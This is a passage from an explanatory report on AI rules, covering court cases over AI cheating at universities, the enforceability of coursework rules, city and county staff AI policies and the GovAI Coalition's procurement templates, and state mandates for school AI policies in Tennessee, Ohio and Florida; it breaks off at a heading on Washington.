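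Minnesota's exam instructions explicitly barred "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools, such as ChatGPT", and Yang challenged the evidence and the procedure, in several proceedings at once, rather than the wording of the rule. McKenzie dismissed his complaint that the university had broken state privacy law by giving his data to ChatGPT and a detector. She had no power to review the discipline itself. Yang had cited no law that stopped a university from using AI software to investigate, and his answers, as they appeared in his exhibits, did not identify him. Her order offers some reassurance to universities worried about uploading student work, but it applies one state's law to exam answers that did not identify the student.

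A federal court dismissed Yang's civil rights suit on 31 October 2025. He had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, which satisfied due process. LCW's summary describes the dismissal as without prejudice, which would let him sue again, but Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claim of arbitrary treatment with prejudice, which would prevent him from bringing that claim again. Both accounts can be right, because the judge considered his separate complaint about procedure premature.

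The Minnesota Court of Appeals then upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. It found substantial evidence for the panel's decision, including irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. The panel had not relied on AI-detection evidence, so the ruling does not settle whether a university can expel someone on a detector's score. The panel had trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, which nobody appears to have tested and which deserves at least as much suspicion as software with a published error rate. Some of Yang's other suits were still open in February, according to Brown. He had already lost his student immigration status because of the expulsion.

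One student, Orion Newby of Adelphi University in New York State, seems to have won. In January 2026 a court overturned a finding that AI had written his paper, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026). The court reportedly found that Adelphi had not given him the appeal its procedures required and had relied too heavily on Turnitin. The report carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, so its details are uncertain. If the report is accurate, the case fits the others fairly well, because Adelphi lost partly for not following its own procedures.

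Students who go to court may also have to give up their anonymity. A University of Michigan student who sued over discipline for AI use could not do so as "Jane Doe", according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

### Can anyone enforce a rule on unsupervised work?

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), three researchers at Australian universities, argue in *Talk is cheap* that most AI rules for coursework are only instructions, which students can ignore. They call such rules discursive changes and contrast them with structural changes, which alter the assessment so that its validity doesn't depend on students' obedience. Traffic-light schemes and assessment scales are discursive on this account. Such schemes may even do harm if they lead a university to believe its assessments are secure.

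Their argument would hold even if detectors identified AI wording perfectly, because a teacher still couldn't tell whether a chatbot had supplied a student's plan or reasoning.

Rules of this kind are hard to enforce, but not impossible. Hingham was able to enforce its rule against a boy who had worked unsupervised because he had left obvious traces. Schools that rely on such rules catch careless students but miss careful ones, which is hard to defend as a way of ranking students. The rules are still worth writing, because honest students want to know what is allowed and institutions need a rule to apply when they find good evidence.

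Supervised exams are the most direct structural response to AI cheating. In a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, called for in-person supervision to become the norm. 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, gives the results of his information requests to every British university in 2024. It says 78 per cent of them used remote online exams, but only 10 per cent had online supervision. Newton wants unsupervised online exams to stop immediately. Unlike essays, which test skills that are hard to examine in a hall, these exams have few advantages beyond convenience.

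Wearable technology is making exam halls harder to secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who called a New Zealand case involving AI glasses "the tip of the iceberg" and warned that banning them would not solve the problem.

In an oral check, the teacher asks students to explain the work they submitted. This tests understanding more than authorship, since a student can study an essay that a chatbot wrote. That may be acceptable for many courses, because the teacher wanted to measure understanding. The main obstacle is time, since ten-minute checks for a class of 200 take more than 33 hours, not counting extra time for students who are anxious or speaking in a second language.

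Checking authorship through recorded drafts takes fewer resources. Hingham's English classes already required pupils to write in an assigned online document so that teachers could replay their work. The record can clear an honest student as well as expose pasted text, which makes it fairer than a detector's score. Karr and colleagues recommend combining drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation. Although a draft history shows how words reached the page, it can't show where the ideas came from. It also puts students under constant observation while they write.

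### Agents in online courses

All of these checks assume that a student at least logs in and submits the work. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions on a computer, weaken that assumption. A student who uses a chatbot still has to submit the text it produces, but by late 2026 an agent could open a course website, work through the reading and quizzes, post in a discussion and submit the assignment with little further help.

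Rules that sort AI use into planning, drafting and editing don't describe work done by an AI agent well, because the student may not have taken part at all. Older rules against letting someone else use one's account or take one's test come closer, though many were presumably written with a person in mind. In November 2026, EdTech's *Writing and Updating K–12 AI Use Policies That Meet the Moment* observed that many schools' AI policies were not keeping pace with agents. The magazine belongs to CDW, which sells technology to schools and so has an interest in urging them to update their policies.

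Agents also weaken evidence that teachers used to trust. Course platforms record when an account opened a page and how long a quiz took, but those records no longer prove that a person was there. The platforms can only partly defend against this. Instructure, which makes the widely used Canvas platform, said in 2025 that it could not block agents running on a student's own device.

A student who let an agent do the weekly work will probably do badly in a supervised exam, so the change matters most for courses taught and assessed entirely online. Many students chose these courses because they have jobs or children or live far from a campus, and for them a supervised exam in person could mean a day's travel and a day's lost pay.

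## How cities and counties set rules for their own staff

City managers seldom need to know whether an employee could have written a memo without a chatbot, but they do need the memo to be right. AI rules for city and county staff therefore deal less with authorship than with harm to residents, such as a wrong answer about a permit, a leaked home address or a biased decision about who gets a service. The rules apply to employees, whose employer controls their computers and can dismiss them.

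GeekWire's *What generative AI means for cities* reported that bias and questions of ownership are bigger problems in the public sector, and that the duty to keep and release public records complicates them further.

### Four early policies

Seattle acted first of the four American cities whose rules became the usual models. It issued an interim policy on 18 April in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in City of Seattle* (Loter, 2023), using a procedure for cases that can't wait for the city's normal policy process. Boston followed on 18 May with *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023), which covered every city agency except the schools. The council in Tempe, Arizona, approved a policy on 15 June (City of Tempe, *Tempe to pursue AI technologies ethically, equitably*, 2023). San José, California, released its guidelines on 20 July and revised them in September.

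The table compares Seattle's and Boston's texts with Tempe's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2023) and the September version of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023).

| | Seattle | Boston | Tempe | San José |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff may do | Use an AI service after requesting it and getting approval, even if it is free | Try public tools such as ChatGPT for drafts, summaries, translation and code | Use AI systems that the department and IT have reviewed | Use public tools through a work account and report the use on a form |
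| What they must check | Bias, offensive content and copyright | All content, especially for the public or for decisions | Each system, twice a year | All output, against several sources |
| What they must disclose | AI content in official work, "in whole or in part" | Any use, with the model and version | That people are dealing with AI or reading its output | AI text that makes up a "substantial portion", and all AI images and video |
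| What they may never enter | Confidential or regulated data, or anything that identifies a member of the public | Sensitive or private information | No specific list; existing data rules apply | Anything unfit for public release |

Cities had different rules for an employee who wanted ChatGPT to summarise residents' comments on a new bus lane. Boston listed this task as an example use, but the employee had to remove confidential details first and read the comments in full before basing a decision on the summary. Seattle required employees to get approval before using ChatGPT at all. San José let them use it without waiting for approval, unless their department had a stricter rule, but everything they pasted in had to be fit for public release.

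Tempe's policy is less helpful to an employee deciding whether to put a resident's letter into a prompt. It covers all kinds of AI, including predictive systems, and mostly deals with how departments choose and monitor them. That makes it better suited to a system that screens applications than to an employee's everyday use of a generative AI tool. The employee would have to look for the answer in the city's other data rules.

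The cities also differed on programming. Boston suggested that AI could let interns and less technical staff work on coding projects, as long as they understood the code before using it. San José prohibited staff from using AI to code until 2025. Cities Today reported that the city's original list of prohibited uses also included evaluating a person or a proposal.

In *The Ethics and Governance of Generative AI*, written for the National League of Cities in October 2023, Jordan, Pine and Geraghty compared the four and concluded that different approaches could suit different needs. Boston and Seattle differed partly in their judgement of what staff would do anyway. Garces, Boston's chief information officer, expected AI to spread quickly and wanted employees to learn with the city, according to *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers* from News From the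 States. Loter advised Seattle's staff not to invest heavily in the technology or use it for critical processes.

### What later versions changed

The City of Seattle's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* replaced an interim policy on 1 November 2023. A person must review AI output before each official use, and departments must document how they do this and keep the records. Staff have to credit the AI system only if they use its text "substantively", and each department interprets that word for itself. The policy also bars tools that can't keep the city's data out of a company's training material, and requires staff to assess racial equity before using a generative AI tool.

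San José seems to have found some of its first rules too demanding, since it later dropped them. In 2023 staff had to record their use of generative AI on a form. According to Government Technology, the city used the form to ask how much time they had saved and request a copy of the conversation. Under the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), staff need to file only one report for each type of use. They need to cite AI text only if AI wrote all of it or if it still reads like AI after editing. Images and video still need a credit in every frame.

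The second test for text is odd because it depends on style, so a careful editor can remove the need for a citation without changing any facts. San José reasoned that citations exist to keep residents' trust and that staff should be editing the text anyway.

Boston's rules changed the most. In 2023 the city encouraged staff to try public chatbots, but the March 2026 version of its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI) Policy* bars them from using any AI tool that isn't in the city's inventory of approved tools. Staff must complete training before they get access to these tools. They may enter any kind of data into tools the city built, but only data of low or medium sensitivity into approved commercial ones.

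The policy also bans uses such as deciding who is eligible for a service, reviewing job applicants' résumés and impersonating someone without consent. In 2023 the guidelines recommended outside products for transcribing and summarising meetings. Staff may now use only city tools for this, and everyone in the meeting must first give informed consent. The policy omits the old instruction to disclose every use, however small.

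The date of the rewrite is unclear. Boston's version history gives January 2025, but Garces was still describing an update as planned after a staff survey that spring.

That survey gives an idea of how many people the rules affect. City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that about six in ten respondents had tried generative AI and one in four used it weekly at work. News From the States gave the weekly figure as 60 per cent, probably confusing it with the share who had ever tried it. Just over a fifth of eligible employees answered, and the survey left out schools, police, fire, public health and the library, so the results don't describe the whole workforce.

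### What 21 local policies had in common

In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology analysed public AI policy documents from 21 American cities and counties and found five trends, which the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* lists. The documents drew on federal, state and other local guidance, tied AI use to existing legal duties, and aimed to reduce risks such as bias and unreliability. They also prioritised telling the public about AI and having humans oversee decisions.

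The last of these trends also covered accountability. In Boston and San José, employees are responsible for whatever they produce with AI. This rule is useful because it prevents employees from blaming the software for false statements, but it also requires little of the employer. A clerk can be responsible for checking a translation without being able to check it, so Boston's first guidelines told staff to consult someone proficient in the language.

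The Center for Democracy and Technology gave 21 as the number of places whose documents it had analysed, not as a national count. Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption* (2025) later reported that only 21 of roughly 22,000 cities and counties had public AI policies, a claim the Center's figure can't support.

### The GovAI Coalition

When San José's privacy staff asked companies how their products used data and protected privacy, the companies were reluctant to answer, a problem that rules for employees could not solve. Staff in other governments told them they had the same problem. San José proposed that they work together, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023, according to GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. If the September date on San José's guidelines is right, the city was already inviting other agencies to join before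 that meeting.

A single city has little leverage over a large software company, which can afford to lose the sale. The company will find it harder to ignore many cities asking the same questions, and it has to prepare its answers only once. On 13 March 2024 the coalition published an open letter and its first templates. It has since revised the templates and added more. The main ones serve the following purposes.

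| Template | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy | Leadership | Sets the agency's principles, responsibilities and prohibited uses |
| AI Governance Handbook | The agency's AI lead | Turns the policy into procedures for reviewing and managing systems |
| AI FactSheet | Purchasing and legal staff | Asks the vendor about training data, testing, performance and fairness |
| Vendor Agreement | Purchasing and legal staff | Adds contract terms on fixing failures and letting the agency monitor and audit the system |
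| AI Incident Response Plan | Cybersecurity staff | Prepares the agency for an AI system that goes wrong |

The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) requires a review of each AI system, and the department buying it must require technical documentation from the vendor, for example on a FactSheet. Staff who learn that AI has caused harm must report it within 24 hours. If a system stops producing a positive outcome, the city must stop using it, or phase it out where a sudden stop would disrupt services. The policy bans social scoring, emotion analysis and fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety.

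By August 2025, the GovAI Coalition had more than 850 public agencies and 2,500 individual members (GovAI Coalition, 2025). In 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with $150,000 from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change. By then it had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, including some in Canada, Britain and Spain (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*). Officials expected federal nonprofit status to take about nine months.

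Board members will serve as individuals, not as representatives of their cities. The nonprofit plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsorship. Sponsorship needs scrutiny because the coalition began when companies would not answer questions, and some of the most likely sponsors are companies that would have to fill in its FactSheet.

### Membership and adoption

Joining the coalition doesn't commit an agency to using its text. According to the 2025 slides, members have created AI policies from the templates, but no number is given. The slides also report more than 50 FactSheets, and a shared hub with more than 50 contracts. Both totals are small compared with the 850 agencies, though one FactSheet can serve every agency considering the same product.

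The best independent evidence comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University. The team interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Many of the employees had borrowed language from the Vendor Agreement, and cities had also taken questions from the FactSheet. Most of the cities, however, planned to "selectively adopt" only the items they thought most important. The coalition released its first templates halfway through the interviews, so more cities may have adopted them since.

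Agencies that borrow only part of a policy are hard to count because they may take one contract clause and never mention the source. An agency that copies the whole policy may still never fill in a FactSheet. A useful count would draw on signed contracts as well as published policies.

Cities also copied each other without the coalition. The policy in Olympia, Washington, repeats a Seattle principle about valuing "public service innovation to meet our residents' needs". The *Interim Generative AI Policy* of Madison, Wisconsin, uses the same example as San José of something that is not generative AI, a calculation a person has set up in a spreadsheet. The 2023 rules in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, require vendors to let "the County" retrieve prompts and outputs. Chapel Hill is a town, so the clause probably came from a county's policy, and it closely resembles one in Seattle's.

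*Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, the blog of the University of North Carolina's School of Government, warns that a number of policies contain much the same terms, including some that seem "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary". The post says templates are an acceptable starting point but notes that state law, staff numbers and tolerance for risk differ from place to place.

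### Small governments

Most advice on public-sector AI is written for governments that have a technology department. In Pennsylvania, nearly 90 per cent of the 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, and a few employees may do everything from purchasing to payroll. For *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents.

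Two-thirds of respondents used generative AI for work at least monthly, mainly to write, summarise and take meeting notes. More than half said their workplace had introduced a business product such as Microsoft Copilot, but more than a quarter also used free personal accounts. Most had no workplace policy on generative AI. About two-fifths described their leaders' position as neutral or unclear, and only two people said their leaders discouraged AI.

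The sample is small and self-selected, so these shares may not hold for other small towns. Half of the respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier, ahead of money. Respondents also preferred talking to neighbouring governments over reading a formal report. A five-part set of templates is of limited use to a borough where one person would have to lead AI work, manage purchasing and handle cybersecurity.

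Regional bodies can help cities and counties write their rules. In early 2024 Centralina Regional Council, which serves nine counties in North Carolina, held three working sessions with local officials. These led to its *Generative AI Policy Guidance Document for Local Governments*, which contains template wording that members can adapt. Slides from the sessions (Centralina Regional Council, 2024) presented the policy of Tempe, Arizona, as an example, so North Carolina towns could pick up ideas from another state without searching for them. In Michigan, a university programme and the state's municipal league wrote a handbook together, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

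The Municipal Research and Services Center, a nonprofit that advises Washington State's local governments, also collects real AI policies and updated its examples in late May 2026. StateTech's *New Guidance Offers a Blueprint for Local Government AI Governance* (2026) singles out Bellevue's policy, which covers purchasing, bias, records and training. A smaller city may need a policy that covers much less. Lake Forest Park's *General Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* lets staff use generative AI for their jobs, provided that a person verifies the output.

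Library staff often come under the city's rules. Boston's 2023 guidelines exempted only the schools, so they covered the public library. An English parish council, which may employ one part-time clerk, probably has even less capacity to write a policy than a Pennsylvania borough, but most evidence from outside the United States comes from larger places. The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) describes examples of city-level rulemaking, which it calls "AI localism", in places such as Reykjavík and Manchester. They include staff guidelines that sort uses by risk.

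### Prompts as public records

San José warned its staff in 2023 that anything they typed into a chatbot for work, and any answer it gave, might have to be released, even if they used a personal device or account. A separate work account makes the records easier to find and keeps an employee's private conversations out of a records search. Seattle went further and required staff to be able to retrieve their prompts and outputs on request.

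Chatbot records are hardest to retrieve when employees use free tools. Coates' Canons notes that a public chatbot's log may exist only in a temporary browser file or in an employee's personal account, where the government can't easily reach it. Under North Carolina law, records made in the course of public business are public wherever they are kept, with some exceptions. A town may therefore have to produce a log that it can't get from an employee's personal account.

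In 2025 the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used Washington's public-records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from officials in Everett and Bellingham. The officials had used the chatbot for everyday writing such as letters and policy drafts. A conversation can show what an official asked for and how much of the answer ended up in the finished letter, whereas a label on the letter shows only that AI helped. Requests like these are a check on staff, but they cover only conversations that a city has kept and can find.

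Some cities limit the records they create. Long Beach, California, lets staff transcribe meetings in Microsoft Teams but asks them to turn transcription off during sensitive discussions, partly because a faulty transcript could become public. The concern is reasonable, since transcription software makes mistakes, but the advice could also keep the public from seeing an accurate account of a controversial discussion.

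Disclosure labels also have problems. Coates' Canons asks whether an employee should label a document if AI only suggested the first ideas, or report each of several dozen prompts. Governments don't make staff credit other office software, and the post suggests considering whether AI needs different treatment. Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires staff to document and disclose AI use only in public-facing or sensitive work, such as translating public notices or supporting decisions on eligibility. That is probably a better test than San José's test of style, because it depends on what could go wrong for the resident.

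### Whether staff follow the rules

Using AI at work without the employer's knowledge or permission is often called shadow AI. The largest figures come from a 2025 survey of employees in general by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. According to Coates' Canons, 58 per cent regularly used AI at work, and 70 per cent of those used free public tools. Nearly half of employees said they had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public tools, and 59 per cent had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

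A more recent survey of American public-sector workers, also cited there, found that 72 per cent used AI at work. Only 32 per cent of those users had access to a product designed for organisations. More than a third of the workers surveyed were unsure whether their employer had a formal AI policy.

These numbers show that many people use tools their employer hasn't supplied, but this doesn't necessarily break a rule. A Boston employee using a free ChatGPT account was following the city's advice in 2023 but would be violating its policy in 2026. A borough with no policy may have no rule against using such tools. The figure on sensitive information is more worrying, because entering such information into an AI tool could breach a privacy law whether or not the employer has an AI policy.

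Cities have begun to look for AI tools that employees use without formal review. Louisville, Kentucky, has a pilot project to identify them, according to the National League of Cities' *Local Leaders Navigate AI Governance, Infrastructure and Community Conversations* (2026). The city wants to understand current practice and find gaps before it sets safeguards. If it punished every employee it found using these tools, staff would have good reason to use AI on their own phones instead.

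Seattle, San José and Olympia can dismiss employees for breaking their AI rules. Tempe told a committee to work out the consequences for violations and develop regular audits. Published accounts of these policies include no cases of employees being disciplined and no audit results showing how often staff comply, so there is little evidence that anyone checks compliance. Discipline is often confidential, however, and some cases may never have become public.

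### Why purchasing rules bind more firmly

A rule against pasting a resident's file into a chatbot depends on the employee remembering it at the time. If a purchasing rule requires the IT department to approve a product, someone has to ask what data it collects before an employee can get a licence, and the contract can forbid the company to train on that data. The city can enforce that contract even if no employee reads the AI policy.

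In a full competitive purchase, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, the city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals, staff score them and lawyers negotiate a contract. The city can ask about bias or accuracy at each stage. But the procedures are decades old and apply equally to pencils and school buses, and the usual questions about software concern security and compatibility. One participant's team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk of wrong answers.

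A contract can also commit a city to a bad decision. Cities generally had to sign before they could use the product, and once problems appeared, several employees regretted terms they had accepted. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that the contract entitled it to five support calls.

Many AI tools never go through this process. Cities let employees buy inexpensive items with a government purchasing card, without competition or a negotiated contract, because low-priced purchases used to carry little risk. A free chatbot or an inexpensive monthly subscription falls below the price limit for these purchases, yet employees can give it the same confidential files they would give a million-dollar system. An IT leader whom the study calls Adrian said his department often learned of such purchases only afterwards. In one case, an employee used a free transcription tool that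 could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

Cities can close this gap by basing review on the kind of product instead of its price. Seattle's rule covers free software, and Chapel Hill requires approval before an employee opens an account with an AI service. Three of the seven cities in the study had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap tools. One ran its review through a central purchasing system that staff already used, so an employee there was fairly confident of catching new AI systems. The seven cities were mostly large or medium-sized, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, so such reviews are probably rarer elsewhere.

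Supplying a good alternative may do more than even a strict review, which can't stop an employee from opening a free website on a personal phone. San Francisco gives its employees Copilot Chat and "strongly" discourages tools that the city hasn't bought or vetted, but doesn't ban them outright (City of San Francisco, 2025). Employees with easy access to a secure tool have less reason to use a personal account, which may be why Boston, San José and Long Beach have all moved towards tools the city provides.

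Cities can also avoid a full review by sharing contracts. A city can often join an agreement that another government has already negotiated, which saves months, but Johnson and colleagues found that cities doing this often did not renegotiate the terms. The GovAI Coalition's contract hub makes such sharing easier. Every later city can benefit if the first city included the coalition's Vendor Agreement, but otherwise the hub could spread a weak contract.

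Approved products also change after the city has bought them. Under Seattle's policy, staff need no new approval when a company adds generative AI to software the city already uses, though the IT department can withdraw permission or restrict the new features. This was practical in 2023, when a new feature usually helped with drafting. By 2026 it could be an agent that sends messages or alters a database, and a rule that a person must review the output before using it comes too late if the agent has already deleted records. Coates' Canons advises local governments to state whether staff may run agents on government devices and how much the agents may do on their own.

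## When states began to require local policies

By late February 2024, at least seven states had published AI guidance for their schools, according to K-12 Dive. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* listed 27 by August 2025, and Playlab counted 40 states and Puerto Rico in September 2026. Most of this guidance was optional. California's education department wrote that its first guidance was "in no way, required to be followed".

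A mandate is a law or state rule that requires local institutions to adopt an AI policy. The lightest mandates, such as those in Tennessee and Ohio, require only that a policy exist. A state can also list the clauses that every policy must contain, as Florida did, or make districts follow the state's own guidance. Kessler (2026), in *K-12 AI Policy Compared*, reports that a Maryland law in force since June 2026 gives districts 120 days to adopt policies "aligned" with state guidance and requires an AI coordinator in every school system. The districts' freedom will depend on how closely the state expects their policies to match its guidance.

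The table compares the duties in AGORA's *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* (2024), the Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* and the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, in the version sent to the State Board for a vote.

| | Tennessee | Ohio | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Law of March 2024 | State budget of 2025 | State Board rule of September 2026 |
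| What school boards must adopt | A policy on AI in teaching and assignments | A policy on AI, which can be the state's model | An AI amendment to the internet safety policy, with 15 required elements |
| Deadline | In force for the 2024–25 school year | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Penalty in the text | None for school boards | None | None |
| What they must send the state | The policy and an enforcement plan, every 1 July | Nothing | A list of the AI tools in use, with how often and how long students use them |

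### Tennessee's yearly report

Tennessee's law covers the use of AI by students, teachers and staff "for instructional and assignment purposes". It doesn't require school boards to allow or forbid anything, so a board could apparently comply with a one-line ban or a one-line policy leaving every decision to teachers.

The yearly report is more demanding. By 1 July each board must send the state education department its policy and describe how it will enforce it in the coming school year. Enforcement is hard to describe honestly when teachers often can't prove that a pupil used AI. The Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024), which summarises new laws for schools, mentioned the compliance report but not the requirement to describe enforcement.

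The first report was due less than four months after the law took effect, and the department had given boards no recommendations. Jonathan Criswell, superintendent of the Milan Special School District, told K-12 Dive that most districts would probably rely at first on a model policy from the Tennessee School Boards Association that met the law's minimum requirements. In June, a month before the deadline, Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* (2024) reported that several districts were still finalising their policies.

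Playlab states that most Tennessee districts adopt the association's model policy word for word, but gives no source. Criswell's forecast makes that plausible. The state department should be able to check, since boards have had to send it their policies every July since 2024. However, no count of how many complied has been widely reported.

Tennessee was stricter with its public universities. Their governing boards had until 1 July 2025 to publish an AI policy and send it to two legislative committee chairs. A board that failed to do so had to appear before a joint committee within 60 days to explain why. School boards face nothing similar, perhaps because legislators can summon a few university boards much more easily than every school board in the state.

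The policies also left many legal questions open. *Teaching and Shielding* (Jayashankar, 2025), an article for the law firm Butler Snow, lists student privacy, academic integrity, the rights of pupils with disabilities and the liability of software companies. A second law, passed in 2025, directed the state department to provide guidance and pay for training, both of which districts had needed a year earlier.

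### Ohio's model policy

Ohio's four-sentence requirement gave the state education department until the end of 2025 to write a model policy. School districts, charter schools and specialist science and technology schools had another six months to adopt either the model or a policy of their own. Tennessee had required policies earlier, so Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025), which called Ohio "one of the first", was more accurate than WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026).

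Andrew Brenner, who chairs the Ohio Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how they would use AI in the classroom. He expected a policy to help students and teachers use it ethically and productively. The law left schools to choose their own approach.

The department announced the model policy on 30 December 2025, a day before its own deadline. Districts could adopt it "as written or customize to meet local needs" (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025). The text has blanks for the district's name, so a board could in principle comply by filling them in and voting to adopt the policy.

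A school board that adopts the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) would prohibit everyone from using AI tools that the district hasn't approved. Assignments could not require a tool that the district can't provide. Students could use AI to support their work, for example with brainstorming or feedback, but not to replace it. The document's definition of generative AI excludes autocomplete and the spelling and grammar suggestions common in word processors.

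Much of the rest of the model leaves decisions to others. Teachers set the expectations for each assignment. The district "should specify procedures" for investigating suspected misuse, but the model contains none, so a board that copied it unchanged would still have to write them. Chris Woolard, a senior official at the department, told a meeting covered by Government Technology that he fully expected to revise the model as the technology changed.

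The model policy gives parents a small role. Its suggested working group consists of educators, other staff, board members, students, local businesses and colleges. Parents aren't included by default, but districts can add them. Districts are also asked to keep parents informed and give them opportunities for feedback.

### What Ohio's deadline produced

Many Ohio districts had no formal policy before the deadline, although Franklin, Tipp City and Northmont had already adopted one, according to a summary on Children Info Bank. The summary also reports that the Ohio School Boards Association saw no clear trend in whether schools were adopting its templates. In June 2026, weeks before the deadline, the Beaver Local School District board was still discussing the requirement (Morning Journal, *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity*, 2026). That September, *How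 are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) found that each district was carrying out the requirement in its own way.

No statewide figure has been widely reported for how many districts met the deadline or how many adopted the model policy unchanged, partly because the law doesn't require districts to submit their policies to anyone. Legislators did tell the department to collect data on how schools use AI, but a school's use of AI doesn't indicate whether it has a policy.

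Ohio could still provide a good test of what a mandate does. Researchers could collect policies from Ohio and from a neighbouring state that only gave advice, such as Indiana, and compare how many boards in each state had a policy before the 2025 law and after July 2026. They could then search the Ohio policies for wording copied from the state model. A survey of teachers in both states would show whether the new policies had made the rules clearer.

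Even that comparison would not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the template, because Ohio's boards got both together. Comparing Ohio with California would help. California published a model policy in June 2026 but, as Kessler explains, left districts free to adopt it, adapt it, write their own or do nothing. If Californian boards adopted their state's text about as often as Ohio's boards adopted theirs, the deadline probably mattered less than the template.

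Montana is a rougher comparison. GovTech found three districts there still considering their association's wording in June 2026. Beaver Local was no further along that month, but it had a deadline to vote.

### Florida's required clauses

Florida's education department acted after the Legislature failed to act. Tallahassee Reports' *New Requirement for Schools* describes how a bill to regulate AI companies, one of Governor Ron DeSantis's priorities, failed in 2026. The Florida Senate's *SB 1194* (2026) would have required statewide AI standards for schools and state reviews of districts' compliance, but it died in committee in March.

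The department then scheduled a workshop on a draft rule for 22 June, and the State Board of Education voted on 16 September. The Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026) cites existing statutes as its authority, and News From The States did not expect the rule to need the Legislature's approval. An agency with the right powers can therefore impose a detailed mandate in a few months. The rule itself sets no penalty, but Florida law separately lets the State Board withhold money from districts that break the board's rules.

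Florida's rules give parents the strongest right. Parents will have to opt their children in before the children interact directly with an AI instructional tool, Saunders (2026) reported in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*. The district must tell parents in plain language what the tool is, which grades and subjects will use it and how they can object to its content. It must also offer children who don't take part an AI-free alternative that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality".

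Other clauses deal with choosing and watching the tools:

- Districts must publish a list of approved tools, and review those for children up to fifth grade more closely.
- Tools must keep records of students' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can see them.
- Companies may not sell student data or use it to train commercial AI models.
- Districts may not use AI designed to act as a student's friend or meet a student's emotional needs.

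Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a district has published a list, but districts must also ensure that AI tools are "accurate", which no chatbot could satisfy if the state read the word literally. The research requirement is more realistic, because districts must look at evidence that a tool improves learning but may approve one that nobody has studied. A stricter requirement would have excluded nearly every tool. A Stanford review cited by Kessler found more than 800 papers on AI in schools, of which only 20 had strong causal evidence, and none of those 20 examined students using AI in American classrooms.

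The rule will change what some districts already do. By July 2027, Miami-Dade, whose high schools use Gemini, will have to list the tool publicly, notify parents and restrict it to students whose parents have opted them in. In Palm Beach, parents will have input before a teacher decides whether to limit AI on an assignment.

Its main gap comes from defining an "AI instructional tool" as a generative AI product that the school makes available to students. The clause on academic integrity covers the use of these tools, so it arguably doesn't cover a pupil who gets an essay from a chatbot on her own phone. A district can still punish her under its ordinary rules on cheating, but the state hasn't required it to address such cases. The definition also leaves out systems that don't interact with students, such as a program a teacher uses alone to plan lessons.

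State colleges got a separate rule the same day, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The rule requires their trustees to adopt AI policies. Under the Florida Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions*, students may not use AI on graded work unless the instructor has explicitly permitted it.

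### What state board members reported

Janice Mak, who studies AI and education policy at Arizona State University, surveyed members of the National Association of State Boards of Education in late 2025. Her article, which the Mississippi Free Press republished, doesn't say how many people responded or give the response rate. The survey shows a range of officials' views, but readers can't tell from it how common each view was.

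Respondents said local decisions were the norm whether or not their state had issued guidance. One described their state as a "local control" state, where some districts had banned generative AI. Another said their state had a toolkit, "but policies are all local". A third reported a basic requirement that districts adopt some policy, which fits the laws in Tennessee and Ohio.

These answers describe who made the decisions. Mak also reports broad support for involving families and communities at every level, and one respondent complained that the role of families was "constantly missing from the conversation". None of the respondents she quotes asks for a single state rule, but Mak wants states to give more direction, particularly on what students may do with AI, because otherwise each district has to work out appropriate uses and safeguards alone.

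### What Washington asked for

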